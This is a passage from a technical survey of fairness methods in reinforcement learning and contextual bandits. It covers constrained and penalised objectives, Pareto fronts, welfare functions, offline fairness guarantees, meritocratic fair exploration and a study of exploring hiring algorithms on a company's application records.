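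$$\max_d \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)R(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left|\frac{1}{p_A}\sum_{s \in A,\,a} d(s,a)\rho(s,a) - \frac{1}{p_B}\sum_{s \in B,\,a} d(s,a)\rho(s,a)\right| \le \epsilon$$

Here $R$ is the bank's reward, $\rho$ is the applicant's benefit (1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal), and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' shares of the population. Further equations keep $d$ consistent with how people move between states. The bank recovers the policy by choosing each action in a state with probability proportional to its $d$. The method works only if the number of states is finite and each person's group stays the same.

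This finds the best policy within the limit whenever one exists. Wen and colleagues also prove that the policy may have to make some decisions at random. In their example, majority members always get a benefit of 0.5, while minority members get 0 or 1 depending on one decision. Making that decision by coin toss equalizes the groups' expected benefits, which neither fixed choice can do. If both choices gave the minority 0, no policy could make the groups equal. Lending avoids this problem when the benefit is getting a loan, because the bank can always give everyone the same chance of one.

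For larger problems, Wen and colleagues use a search method that may miss the best policy. It generates a batch of random policies and simulates each one. If enough of them meet the limit, it keeps the most profitable of those. Otherwise, it keeps the policies with the smallest gaps. It then generates the next batch around the policies it kept. At the end, it checks the gap again and returns no policy if the check fails.

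They tested this search on simulated loans, using American credit scores to set the starting figures. The simulated bank had a longer record for white applicants than for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and it was averse to uncertainty. Being refused a loan reduced a person's chance of repaying in future. The limit on the gap was 0.10.

| Policy | Bank's reward, equal lending rates | Gap | Bank's reward, equal opportunity | Gap |
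|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, race not used | 10.43 | 0.42 | 10.43 | 0.37 |
| Limit, ignoring the effects of decisions on applicants | 10.41 | 0.14 | 10.43 | 0.11 |
| Limit, allowing for those effects | 10.40 | 0.10 | 10.43 | 0.10 |
| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

Narrowing the gap in lending rates from 0.42 to 0.10 reduced the bank's reward by about 0.3 per cent. Most of the narrowing came from the limit itself. Also allowing for the effects of decisions only took the gap from 0.14 to 0.10, and made almost no difference under equal opportunity. The researchers chose the strength of those effects by hand, so a real bank might lose more reward under the limit, or find that the effects matter more.

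Wen and colleagues also assume that both groups respond to decisions in the same way. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption, so a refusal can hurt one group more than the other. They also aim to keep the policy within the limit throughout training, unlike in the Lagrangian example. Their algorithm subtracts the lowest plausible benefit for one group from the highest plausible benefit for the other, repeats this with the groups swapped, and uses a policy only if both differences are small enough. It needs a starting policy that is known to be fair. In their lending simulation, that policy was to lend to everybody, which treats the groups equally but which few banks could afford for long.

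The algorithm kept violations close to zero in that simulation. A baseline that treated its estimates as correct lost less reward while learning but violated the limit many times.

Satija and colleagues then adapted *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes a neural network's policy in small steps. One version used a Lagrange multiplier, and the other found the best nearby policy within the limit and then fitted the network to it as closely as possible. They ran the tests on simulated robots rather than people. Some robots had feet with twice the normal size or ten times the normal friction, and in a maze some agents were five times larger than others.

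Plain PPO exceeded the 1,000-point limit on the gap in the running robots' returns, while both fair versions stayed within it. In the maze, every version began outside the limit because the starting policy was already unfair. The fair versions later met the limit, partly by holding back the small agents until the large ones had learned the route.

Philosophers call it *levelling down* when a gap closes because the better-off group loses. A limit on the gap does not prevent this. The example firm could equalise its selection rates by interviewing fewer men and leaving the places empty. Satija and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn against using their algorithms where it would be inappropriate. One remedy is to add a second constraint that neither group may do worse than it does now, although it may be impossible to satisfy both constraints.

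### A penalty in the reward

A penalty is simpler to add than a limit. The developer chooses a weight $w$ and trains the system to maximise

$$J(\pi) - w \times \text{gap}(\pi)$$

This resembles the Lagrangian method, except that the weight stays fixed. In the interview example, a penalty of 10 per unit of shortfall gives B 12.5 per cent of the places, and any penalty of 20 or more gives B the full 15 per cent. A developer who doesn't know the formula for $J$ can't tell that the penalty must be at least 20, and a slightly smaller one produces a policy that still breaks the rule.

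Many developers square the gap, which makes training smoother but weakens the penalty as the gap closes. If the firm subtracts $w(0.15 - x)^2$, the best share is

$$x = \frac{40 + 0.3w}{400 + 2w}$$

A weight of 200 gives 12.5 per cent and a weight of 10,000 gives 14.9 per cent, but no weight gives 15 per cent. In experiments, *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) penalised the square of the gap in equal opportunity at each step. For a given reward, the method had smaller gaps between non-Hispanic white and Black people than the baselines did.

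La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, add a penalty with two parts to PPO and call the result Fair-PPO. In simplified notation, the objective is

$$L_{\text{PPO}} - \lambda\Big(\alpha\,|\bar G_1 - \bar G_0| + \beta\,|\bar V_1 - \bar V_0|\Big)$$

$\bar G_1$ and $\bar G_0$ are the average total rewards the two groups received in the last episode. $\bar V_1$ and $\bar V_0$ are the average rewards the system predicts for them from now on. The $\alpha$ term therefore penalises past gaps between the groups, and the $\beta$ term penalises expected ones. After each episode, the program computes both gaps, puts them on a common scale and subtracts the penalty before it updates the policy. The $\beta$ term can act before a gap appears, but it depends on predictions that are often poor early in training.

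One test used a simulated hospital that receives 300 patients a day. Separate learning programs choose each patient's ward, send escorts to patients who have trouble walking, and move doctors between wards. Slow movement is the protected attribute. La Malfa and colleagues compared Fair-PPO with plain PPO and two earlier methods, FEN and SOTO. FEN switches between efficient and fair sub-policies, while SOTO uses a welfare function.

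| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap in reward between groups | Wait for an escort, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.25 | 105.7 | 6.98 | 4.01 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 | 3.94 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 | 4.07 |
| Plain PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 | 3.94 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 | 4.54 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 | 4.51 |

The lightest penalty in the table left a slightly larger gap than no penalty. The setting that narrowed the gap most cut it by 22 per cent, but the hospital treated 35 per cent fewer patients, and patients who needed an escort waited a little longer than under plain PPO. The smaller gap looks more like levelling down than better care for disabled patients.

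Even the fall from 105.9 to 68.7 patients treated a day may not be due to the penalty. In another comparison in the same paper, which looked at gaps among patients of equal priority, plain PPO treated only 63.9 a day. If the same algorithm can vary that much between experiments, the number might have fallen without the penalty. Every method also sent about half the patients or more to the wrong ward.

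The other test was a game in which agents grow and eat berries, and half of them can move only every second turn. Some Fair-PPO settings narrowed the gap between fast and slow agents, and the agents in those runs spent more time ripening bushes, which helps others. FEN had the smallest gap of all the methods, but its agents ate the berries until hardly any were left. Their rewards were much lower on average than under the other methods, and also more unequal between individual agents.

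### Keeping the objectives apart

Limits and penalties both require a decision about fairness before anyone knows what it will cost. *Multi-objective* reinforcement learning postpones that decision. The system records a list of returns instead of a single one:

$$\mathbf{J}(\pi) = \big(J(\pi),\ -\text{gap}_1(\pi),\ -\text{gap}_2(\pi),\ \dots\big)$$

The goal of training is to find every *non-dominated* policy. A policy is non-dominated if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Together, these policies form the *Pareto front*, the set of available trade-offs between the objectives.

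A menu can include options that no penalty would ever choose. Suppose the firm has three possible policies:

| Policy | Performance | Gap, percentage points | Performance minus 0.3 per point | Performance minus 0.6 per point | Performance minus 0.9 per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 100 | 10 | 97 | 94 | 91 |
| Compromise | 96 | 5 | 94.5 | 93 | 91.5 |
| Equal | 94 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 94 |

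At any weight below 0.6 the unrestricted policy scores highest, and at any weight above 0.6 the equal policy does. The compromise never wins, although it is the best single policy with a gap of 5 points or less. (Picking one of the other two by lot would give the same average gap and an average performance of 97, but a firm may not want to explain that to applicants.)

Cimpean and colleagues used this approach in FAReL, with the simulated company described earlier and a simulated credit-card firm. They trained a *Pareto conditioned network*, a single neural network that can follow many policies. The program plays many episodes and records how each one scored on every objective. It then trains the network to predict the actions taken in the best episodes, given the state, the returns still to come and the number of steps left. To use the network, a company chooses a target combination of performance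 and fairness. After each decision, the program updates the target by subtracting what it has just obtained.

The company built a team of 100 people from at most 1,000 applications. Cimpean and colleagues measured five kinds of group fairness between men and women, and two kinds of individual fairness. They ran each experiment ten times, with 500,000 decisions per run. As a baseline for performance, they trained an ordinary reinforcement learning system that ignored fairness, which reached a reward of 46.5.

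Adding a group measure and an individual measure to the objectives produced policies with high group fairness and only a small loss of performance. But policies trained for performance alone also came close to equality on all five group measures. The simulator counted an applicant as suitable if a score based mainly on skills was at least 0.5, so there was little bias between men and women to remove. The result is therefore weak evidence about firms whose records reflect prejudice. Individual fairness was harder to achieve, and policies that did well on one of the individual measures tended to do badly on the other.

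The credit-card experiment is a better argument for offering a menu of policies. The system had to decide which of up to 1,000 transactions a week to check for fraud, while treating customers on two continents equally. About 10 per cent of the transactions were fraudulent, and the rate differed between the continents. Policies with almost the same reward varied widely on equal opportunity and predictive parity. A company that looked only at the reward could have picked a much less fair policy for almost no extra reward.

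The main weakness of producing a set of policies is that someone still has to choose one. Managers can see how much profit they would give up for fairness, but they can still take the most profitable policy every time. The number of non-dominated policies also grows quickly with the number of objectives, and most training methods need the full list of objectives at the start.

The period over which the program measures fairness also matters. FAReL uses a sliding window of recent decisions, because comparing every new applicant with all earlier ones would take too long. A long window gives less weight to the latest decisions, but fairness over a short window doesn't ensure fairness over a year.

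### Welfare functions

The first three approaches measure a gap, so making the better-off group worse off counts as progress. A welfare function instead adds up how well everyone is doing and gives priority to those who are doing badly. Three versions are common. With $u_1, \dots, u_n$ as the benefits to $n$ groups, they are

$$W_{\text{max-min}} = \min_i u_i \qquad W_{\text{Nash}} = \prod_i u_i \qquad W_{\text{Gini}} = \sum_k w_k u_{(k)}$$

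*Max-min* depends only on the benefit to the worst-off group. *Nash welfare* multiplies the groups' benefits together, so a given percentage gain counts equally for every group. The *generalised Gini* function ranks the groups from worst-off, $u_{(1)}$, to best-off and gives the largest weight to the worst-off. Suppose a city uses a learning system to run a job-training scheme, and three policies raise average weekly pay in two groups by the following amounts (in pounds).

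| Policy | Group A | Group B | Total | Nash | Generalised Gini, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 40 | 10 | **50** | 400 | 19.0 | 10 |
| Mixed | 26 | 17 | 43 | **442** | **19.7** | 17 |
| Equal | 19 | 19 | 38 | 361 | 19.0 | **19** |

The Gini weights determine how egalitarian the result is. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the city would choose the policy with the highest total, and with 0.9 and 0.1 it would choose the equal policy. None of the three functions would rank first a policy that gave both groups 5 pounds, but a system that only minimised the gap would rank it level with the equal policy.

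These functions apply to each group's average benefit, which nobody knows until the system has made many decisions. The training program therefore runs the current policy, estimates each group's average and calculates how much a small gain to each group would add to $W$. It then updates the policy as if those amounts were fixed weights in an ordinary reward, and repeats the process. Under Nash welfare, a group's weight is proportional to $1/u_i$, so if A averages 40 pounds and B averages 10, an extra pound for B counts four times as much as an extra pound for A.

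Max-min is the most likely of the three to go wrong. It ranks a policy higher for raising B from 10 pounds a week to 10.10, even if A loses 29.90 pounds a week. Its weights also jump whenever a different group becomes the worst-off, which can make training unstable. Nash welfare is smoother, but it works only if every benefit is positive. Changing the units for one group doesn't affect how Nash welfare ranks policies, whereas the other two functions need benefits that are comparable between groups.

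Nash welfare belongs to the family of functions that SOTO used in the hospital test. SOTO treated more than twice as many patients as plain PPO, but the gap between disabled and other patients was larger. Such results are to be expected from a welfare function, because it sets no limit on inequality. Legality under anti-discrimination law often depends on the gap between groups, so a policy can maximise welfare and still be unlawful.

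Cimpean and colleagues point out that welfare functions suit problems where sharing out a resource is the only objective. A hiring firm must also consider its own performance. It could count itself as another party in the function, but then it would have to decide how much profit has the same value as one interview. And if the function covers individuals instead of groups, it can help the worst-off without showing, for example, that most of them are women.

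### A guarantee from past records

A limit that holds in training may fail on new applicants, because the measured gap is only an estimate. In *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019) address this with a method called RobinHood. It learns from past records without making new decisions, and accepts whatever definition of fairness the user writes. The user also chooses a probability $\delta$, such as 5 per cent, and Metevier and colleagues prove that the method returns an unfair policy with probability at most $\delta$.

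The method splits the records in two. It uses the first part to find a promising policy and the second to test it. Since the records come from an older policy, it has to reweight them to estimate how the new one would have performed:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the information about person $i$, $a_i$ is the action that the old policy $\pi_0$ took, and $r_i$ is the reward. If the old policy had a 10 per cent chance of interviewing a person and the new one has a 50 per cent chance, that person's result counts five times. If the old policy never interviewed people like that, we can't tell from the records how they would have done.

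The test then calculates how large the true gap could plausibly be. Suppose the firm allows B's selection rate to be at most 10 percentage points below A's, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of error. In the second part of the records, which covers 400 people from A and 100 from B, the new policy would select 23 per cent of A and 17 per cent of B. The measured gap is 6 points, but with so few people the true gap could be as large as about 13, so the policy fails and the method returns "no solution found". With ten times as many people and the same rates, the upper estimate falls to about 8 points and the policy passes.

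That answer can therefore mean either that no fair policy exists or that there is too little data to tell. The answer is more likely when groups are small. It is also more likely when the new policy differs greatly from the old one, because a few heavily weighted records then dominate the estimate. The firm can collect more data, accept a higher risk or relax the limit, but it can't keep testing new policies on the same records until one passes. If each unfair policy has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the firm tries 20 of them in independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

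When the method returns "no solution found", the firm still has to select people in the meantime. If it keeps using its old policy, which may be less fair than the one it has just rejected, the method's guarantee still holds, but it doesn't protect applicants from unfair selection.

Metevier and colleagues tested the method on a tutoring system with real users, German credit records and ProPublica's data on reoffending. In each case it found fair policies that performed about as well as those from other bandit methods. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that the method is hard to use on large datasets with many features, and that its strict guarantee can greatly reduce performance. That paper combines reweighting with a model that predicts rewards, and trains the policy in small steps.

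The guarantee also depends on future applicants resembling those in the records. As a bandit method, RobinHood assumes that decisions don't change who applies next, so it can't guarantee long-term fairness in lending or hiring.

### What each approach requires

| Approach | What the developer must decide or know first | What is guaranteed | Protected attribute in training | Protected attribute in use |
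|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | The largest acceptable gap and, for a linear programme, how people respond to decisions | The limit holds if the model of people's responses is right (linear programme) or training has settled on a policy that meets it (Lagrangian) | Needed | Optional, though the policies of Wen and Satija and their colleagues can use it |
| Penalty | How much performance to give up for each unit of the gap | Nothing about the size of the gap | Needed | Optional |
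| Separate objectives | Which measures to include | Nothing, but the developer can see estimated trade-offs before choosing | Needed | Optional |
| Welfare function for groups | How to measure benefits, and how much priority the worst-off should get | Nothing about the size of the gap | Needed | Optional |

A statistical test on held-out records can strengthen any of these methods, because it works however the developer produced the policy. For a firm that must stay below a known limit, a constraint followed by such a test seems the best choice. A penalty is easier to program, but its weight has no obvious meaning to a manager or a court. Separate objectives make more sense when the people responsible disagree about how much fairness is worth. Welfare functions make more sense when the aim is to distribute something useful, such as medical care or training.

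Leaving the attribute out of the finished policy may reduce the legal risk of treating people differently by race or sex, but it usually makes a given gap harder to close because the policy has to rely on proxies. Suppose 40 women and 80 men among the firm's applicants have a certain feature. If the firm favours that feature to interview 12 more women, it will also interview about 24 more men, and the 36 people who lose their places will include some women.

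If a firm has to estimate sex or race for training, errors in the estimates affect the trained policy. In the earlier example, such errors made a true selection ratio of 0.6 look like 0.75, so the firm's decisions would have satisfied a constraint that required 0.75.

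## Fairness while the system is still learning

Most of the methods in the previous section evaluate a policy after training. But a firm that learns from its own interviews makes decisions about real applicants while it learns, and some of those decisions are partly experiments. Whether these experiments wrong applicants or help them depends on who bears the burden and on what would happen without the experiments.

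Suppose the example firm has one interview place left and two candidates for it. It has interviewed many people like candidate 1, and its model estimates the chance that an interview leads to a hire at 0.20, give or take 0.02. Candidate 2 has an unusual background, and the estimate is 0.15, give or take 0.10. A *greedy* rule picks candidate 1, who has the higher estimate. An *upper confidence bound* rule compares the tops of the two ranges, 0.22 and 0.25, and picks candidate 2. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) proposed a third rule, under which the firm has to toss a coin because the ranges overlap.

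Each time the firm chooses candidate 2, it makes 0.05 fewer hires on average, or one fewer in every 20 such choices. If these are 95 per cent ranges and the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a one-in-six chance that people like candidate 2 are the better choice. If the firm discovers that they are, it can use that knowledge only for later applicants.

### Who pays for exploration

The objection to exploration is that it treats one person worse to benefit people who come later. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, give the examples of a medical trial and a parole board. Many people would find it repugnant to give a patient a drug that doctors currently believe is worse, just to be more certain about it.

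Hiring is different because the candidate whose ability is uncertain gets the benefit. The firm and candidate 1 lose out, and candidate 1 can fairly complain that the place went to someone who is probably weaker. Candidate 2 can reply that a greedy firm would never find out whether that is true.

In medicine, the harm from testing can also fall very unevenly on groups. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, show this with a small model; the numbers here are mine. Suppose a new drug works for 50 per cent of patients, but nobody knows that yet. Group A's usual treatment works for 55 per cent and group B's for 75 per cent. Small differences take more tests to detect, so A would need 1,000 tests to be sure that the new drug is worse, and B only 40. Each test means an average of 0.05 fewer cures in A and 0.25 fewer in B.

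| Arrangement | Tests in A / B | Cures lost in A | Cures lost in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 1,000 / 40 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Lowest total cost | 1,000 / 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Nash welfare | 980 / 20 | 49 | 5 | 54 |

Doing all the testing on A keeps the total loss from testing lowest, and B gets the knowledge without bearing any of that loss. Baek and Farias prove that policies with the lowest total loss, including a standard upper-confidence rule, divide the testing this way under a broad set of conditions. Their remedy maximises Nash welfare, where each group's benefit is how much less it loses than it would by learning alone. In a case study with real patient data on warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold, this balanced the benefits across racial and age groups with a small increase in total loss.

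A minority can even do worse because the system has learned from other people. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) constructed a case, loosely based on driving directions, in which a standard upper-confidence algorithm soon serves a minority well when it serves only them, but the minority's losses keep growing when it also serves the majority. In a slightly altered case the majority's presence helps the minority instead, and they proved that no algorithm can always match the better of the two results, with the majority and without it.

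### What happens without exploration

A greedy firm also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, Komiyama and Noda (2020) model a job market in which no employer is prejudiced and both groups are equally skilled. Employers have to learn how to interpret each group's résumés, and they share the results of past hires. If the first few minority hires happen to do badly, employers underrate the group and may never find out that they are wrong.

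Employers who underrate minority candidates get less evidence to correct the mistake when the minority is small. Suppose they underrate these candidates by one standard deviation of skill. With one candidate from each group per job, the minority candidate still looks better 24 per cent of the time, so employers keep getting evidence. With ten majority candidates for every minority candidate, the minority candidate looks best only about 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent under equal treatment. Komiyama and Noda prove that the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero when the groups are the same size, but that the total expected loss grows in proportion to the number of hires when they are not.

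Komiyama and Noda examine two remedies. A government could pay employers to hire as an upper-confidence rule would. Ending the payments once there is enough data on the minority keeps the total subsidy small. The other remedy is the Rooney Rule, which began in American football and requires employers to interview at least one minority finalist for each job. It gives underrated candidates a chance to show what they can do, but it can take a finalist's place from a skilled majority candidate. They therefore prefer it as a temporary measure.

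Exploration isn't always necessary. Kannan and colleagues prove that a greedy rule learns well when people's features vary enough at random. If each option has its own relationship between features and results, the rule also needs some starting data on each option. Under similar conditions, Raghavan and colleagues find that the majority's harmful effect on the minority almost vanishes. In Komiyama and Noda's model, however, several candidates belong to the same group, so a large group can crowd out a small one. Varied résumés may therefore not solve the problem for an employer with few records of a small group.

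### Meritocratic fairness

The coin toss comes from a principle called *meritocratic fairness*, which forbids favouring a worse candidate over a better one at any point, including while the system is learning. Let $f_j(x_j^t)$ be the true expected reward from choosing candidate $j$ in round $t$, and $\pi_j^t$ the probability that the system chooses that candidate. The system is *δ-fair* if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds in every round and for every pair of candidates:

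$$\pi_j^t > \pi_{j'}^t \quad \text{only if} \quad f_j(x_j^t) > f_{j'}(x_{j'}^t)$$

This definition compares people by their expected reward, so it doesn't need an outside judgement of who resembles whom, as individual fairness by similarity does. It also doesn't require equal selection rates for groups. A firm that knew everyone's true chances could satisfy it without losing any reward by always picking the best candidate. Satisfying it is harder when the firm doesn't know those chances, because it can't favour anyone until it is nearly certain who is better.

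The greedy rule and the upper-confidence rule both break this principle in the example, because either candidate could be the better one. Giving each a 50 per cent chance follows the principle whichever candidate is better.

With three candidates the rule becomes stranger. Suppose candidate 3 has an estimate of 0.04, give or take 0.03.

| Candidate | Range | Chance of the interview now | Chance after the firm learns more about people like candidate 2 |
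|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 to 0.22 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 to 0.25, later 0.13 to 0.17 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.07 | 1/3 | 0 |

Candidate 3's range is far below candidate 1's, so candidate 3 is almost certainly worse, but candidate 2's range overlaps both. The firm must treat 3 like 2 and 2 like 1, so all three get the same chance. Joseph and colleagues call this *chaining*. Their algorithm works with a fixed set of options, such as categories of loan applicant. It finds the option with the highest upper limit, keeps every option connected to it by a chain of overlapping ranges, and permanently drops the rest. It then chooses at random among the options it kept and updates the range for the one it chose. The ranges gradually narrow, and the chain breaks.

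The fair algorithm learns slowly. With $k$ options, ordinary algorithms start to do well after a number of rounds proportional to $k$, while the fair algorithm needs a number proportional to $k^3$. Doubling the number of options therefore makes it take about eight times as long. Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can do better in the worst case. If the options' true values are about $1/k$ apart, telling neighbouring options apart takes around $k^2$ observations of each, and the system has to spread its choices over all $k$ options until then.

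When the system also uses information about each person, the reward lost to fairness depends on how reward relates to that information. The loss stays manageable if each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, but it can grow exponentially with the number of features if the reward depends on meeting several unknown conditions at once, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no past default. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) gives better guarantees for the fixed-amount case, with fewer assumptions about the choices available.

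### Fair learning over many steps

Choosing at random slows learning far more when one decision affects the next. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2017) extends the rule to Markov decision processes by comparing actions on their long-term discounted reward. This lets a system accept a lower immediate reward for a larger one later, but only if it has already learned that the later reward exists.

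Their example of what goes wrong is a row of states with two actions, one that moves the system a step along the row and one that sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, whose reward could be 0.5 or 1. Until the system reaches the last state, it has no evidence that either action is better, so a fair system has to choose between them with equal probability at every step. To reach the end of a row of 10 states, it has to choose to move along nine times in a row, which takes 1,022 steps on average. With 20 states it takes about a million steps, while a system without the fairness rule could get there in 19. A firm would face a similar problem if recruiting from a new region brought benefits only after many uninterrupted years of effort.

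The time needed is therefore exponential in the number of states. It remains exponential even if the system may favour a worse action by a small margin of probability. *Approximate-action fairness* reduces the time by letting the system favour a worse action, provided it is worse by no more than a tolerance $\alpha$. Discounting makes very distant rewards too small to exceed the tolerance, so the system no longer has to investigate them before favouring an action. The time is then polynomial in the number of states and exponential only in $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead the system looks.

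How much this helps depends on the discount factor. With two actions, the exponential part is around $2^{10}$, or 1,024, at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it is around $2^{100}$, a number with 31 digits. Jabbari and colleagues prove that some such exponential dependence is unavoidable, so their result is of little use to a decision-maker who values future rewards almost as much as immediate ones.

A tolerance of 0.10 also has the awkward effect of letting the firm favour candidate 1, the greedy choice, while still forbidding it to favour candidate 2, the exploratory one. Candidate 2 can be better than candidate 1 by at most 0.07 (0.25 against 0.18), which is within the tolerance, but worse by as much as 0.17 (0.05 against 0.22), which exceeds it.

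Jabbari and colleagues point out another gap, which affects the strict rule as well. The rule forbids favouring a worse option but doesn't require favouring a better one. A firm would comply even if it chose men whenever they were better and tossed a coin whenever women were better.

### Biased measures of merit

A more basic objection is that "merit" here means whatever the reward measures. If the reward is 1 when interviewers hire someone, and the interviewers are prejudiced, the rule allows decisions that reflect their prejudice. Suppose fair interviewers would hire people with candidate 2's background 24 per cent of the time, but the actual interviewers hire them only 15 per cent of the time. More interviews would narrow the range around 0.15, and the firm could then favour candidate 1 without breaking the rule.

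Joseph and colleagues' model allows a separate relationship between features and reward for each group, so a test score can count for less among people who could afford coaching. This corrects for bias in the features but not in the outcomes. Komiyama and Noda cite evidence that evaluations are often biased. For example, recommendation letters for women and men in academic medicine differ systematically, and students give higher ratings to a teacher they believe is male.

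Meritocratic fairness is meant as a minimum standard. It would stop a firm from passing over people it knows to be better and dismissing people it knows little about. But it gives the firm no reason to doubt its own measure of success. Later versions of the rule deal mainly with other problems. For example, *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* describes one that can be applied without knowing who belongs to which group.

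### An experiment on a firm's hiring records

The best evidence on exploration in hiring comes from Li and colleagues. Their program uses the upper-confidence rule, so it breaks meritocratic fairness by design. The researchers had records of 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company interviewed about one applicant in 20.

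They built two programs from the 2016–17 records, which included 2,617 interviewed applicants. The supervised program estimates each applicant's chance of a hire with a form of logistic regression. The exploring program starts from the same estimate and adds a bonus for unfamiliarity:

$$\text{score} = \text{estimated chance} + 1.96\sqrt{(x-\bar x)^\top V^{-1}(x-\bar x)}$$

Here $x$ lists the applicant's features, $\bar x$ is the average of those features among people in the training data, and $V$ measures how much those people varied. If the only feature were a degree that 5 per cent of the 2,617 people had, the bonus would be about 0.17 for an applicant with the degree and 0.01 for one without. The real program calculates the bonus from all the features together, including race, sex, education and work history.

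Li and colleagues then ran both programs on the 39,947 applications from 2018–19 in rounds of 100, updating the programs after each round. The programs chose as many people as the recruiters had. The programs' hire rates are estimates.

| Who chose | Black or Hispanic | White | Asian | Interviews leading to a hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 33.8% | 56.8% | 10% |
| Supervised program | 4.2% | 40.2% | 55.5% | 32% |
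| Exploring program | 24.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% | 27% |
| Exploring program without race, ethnicity or sex | 14.1% | 22.6% | 63.3% | Slightly below 27% |
| Supervised program with quotas | 18.6% | 23.7% | 57.7% | About 10% |
| *All applicants* | 13.3% | 28.5% | 58.2% | |

The exploring program more than doubled the Black and Hispanic share of interviews. Its estimated hire rate was nearly three times the recruiters', but exploring left it five points below the supervised program's. Almost all the extra interviews were taken from Asian applicants, whose share fell by 14 points, or about 320 of the 2,275 interviews. Asian applicants were the most familiar group in the data, so they got smaller bonuses. Some probably lost interviews partly because of their race, which is the legal risk of exploration mentioned earlier.

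The version without race, ethnicity or sex avoids that risk, at least in its direct form. It chose Black and Hispanic applicants at close to their share of the pool. The Asian share rose above the recruiters' level, because the program no longer had access to the trait Asian applicants shared, and their other features made them look more unusual. An employer worried about the law would probably have to settle for this smaller gain.

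The quota version had to match the make-up of the applicant pool within every 100 applications. Li and colleagues attribute its poor hire rate of 10 per cent to timing, since it had to take about one Black or Hispanic applicant per round whether or not a strong one had applied, but that can't be the whole explanation. Even if the company had hired none of these applicants, a rate of 32 per cent among everyone else would have given 26 per cent overall. Either the rigid rounds also led to worse choices among the other applicants, or the estimate is inaccurate. A quota applied over a whole year might do much better.

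### Estimating how unseen candidates would have done

Li and colleagues dealt with the problem of selective labels in three ways.

The first test covered only the applicants whom the company had interviewed. It used a model of the recruiters' past choices to rank these applicants by how much recruiters would like them, and compared that ranking with the programs' scores. The company had hired 16.6 per cent of the applicants whom the exploring program, but not the recruiter model, put in the top half. It had hired 6.3 per cent of those whom the recruiter model, but not the exploring program, put there. The test uses real outcomes, but recruiters may have done their most useful work before the interviews, by rejecting hopeless applicants.

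The hire rates in the table come from a second method, which reweights the interviewed applicants to resemble the people each program chose. This method is valid only if recruiters didn't act on relevant information missing from the records. That assumption is fairly plausible because recruiters never met the applicants and worked from a standard online form. But they did see some details that the data lacks, such as the name of a university, where the data gives its rank.

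The third method uses the company's practice of assigning applicants to recruiters at random. Some recruiters were much more lenient than others, so some people got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient one. Among these borderline applicants, interviews led to a hire for 8.5 per cent of those with high exploration scores and 6.3 per cent of those with low scores. The difference is in the expected direction but well within the margin of error. Random assignment gives stronger support to the reweighting. If recruiters were good at spotting hidden quality, the applicants chosen by stricter recruiters should have done better, but they did not.

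Together, the methods provide good evidence that the programs would have chosen better than the recruiters did, but the exact figure of 27 per cent is much less certain.

### How far the hiring result extends

The test was retrospective, which may inflate the gain in diversity. If the exploring program chose 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn from only those five, so its uncertainty stayed high and it kept giving large bonuses. In live use the bonuses would shrink faster, and the Black and Hispanic share would then depend on how well those applicants did. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either program learned much during the 16 months. In simulations where they made one group's applicants steadily better, the exploring program detected the change sooner than the supervised one. When they made a minority group's applicants worse, it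 cut that group's interviews drastically.

Li and colleagues counted an applicant as high quality if managers made an offer and the applicant accepted it, so the measure includes any prejudice among the managers. Results were similar when the programs predicted offers alone. Performance ratings would be a better check, but the researchers could compare them with the programs' scores for only 180 employees, and managers' ratings can be biased too. Among those employees, the exploring program's scores had no clear relationship with top ratings, while the people recruiters favoured tended to do worse.

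Gajane and colleagues treat the study as evidence that reinforcement learning is a viable route to fairer decisions. The evidence covers contextual bandits at one company hiring for highly skilled jobs. The study did not test whether the programs' choices would change who applied later, and such effects are the main reason for using a full Markov decision process.

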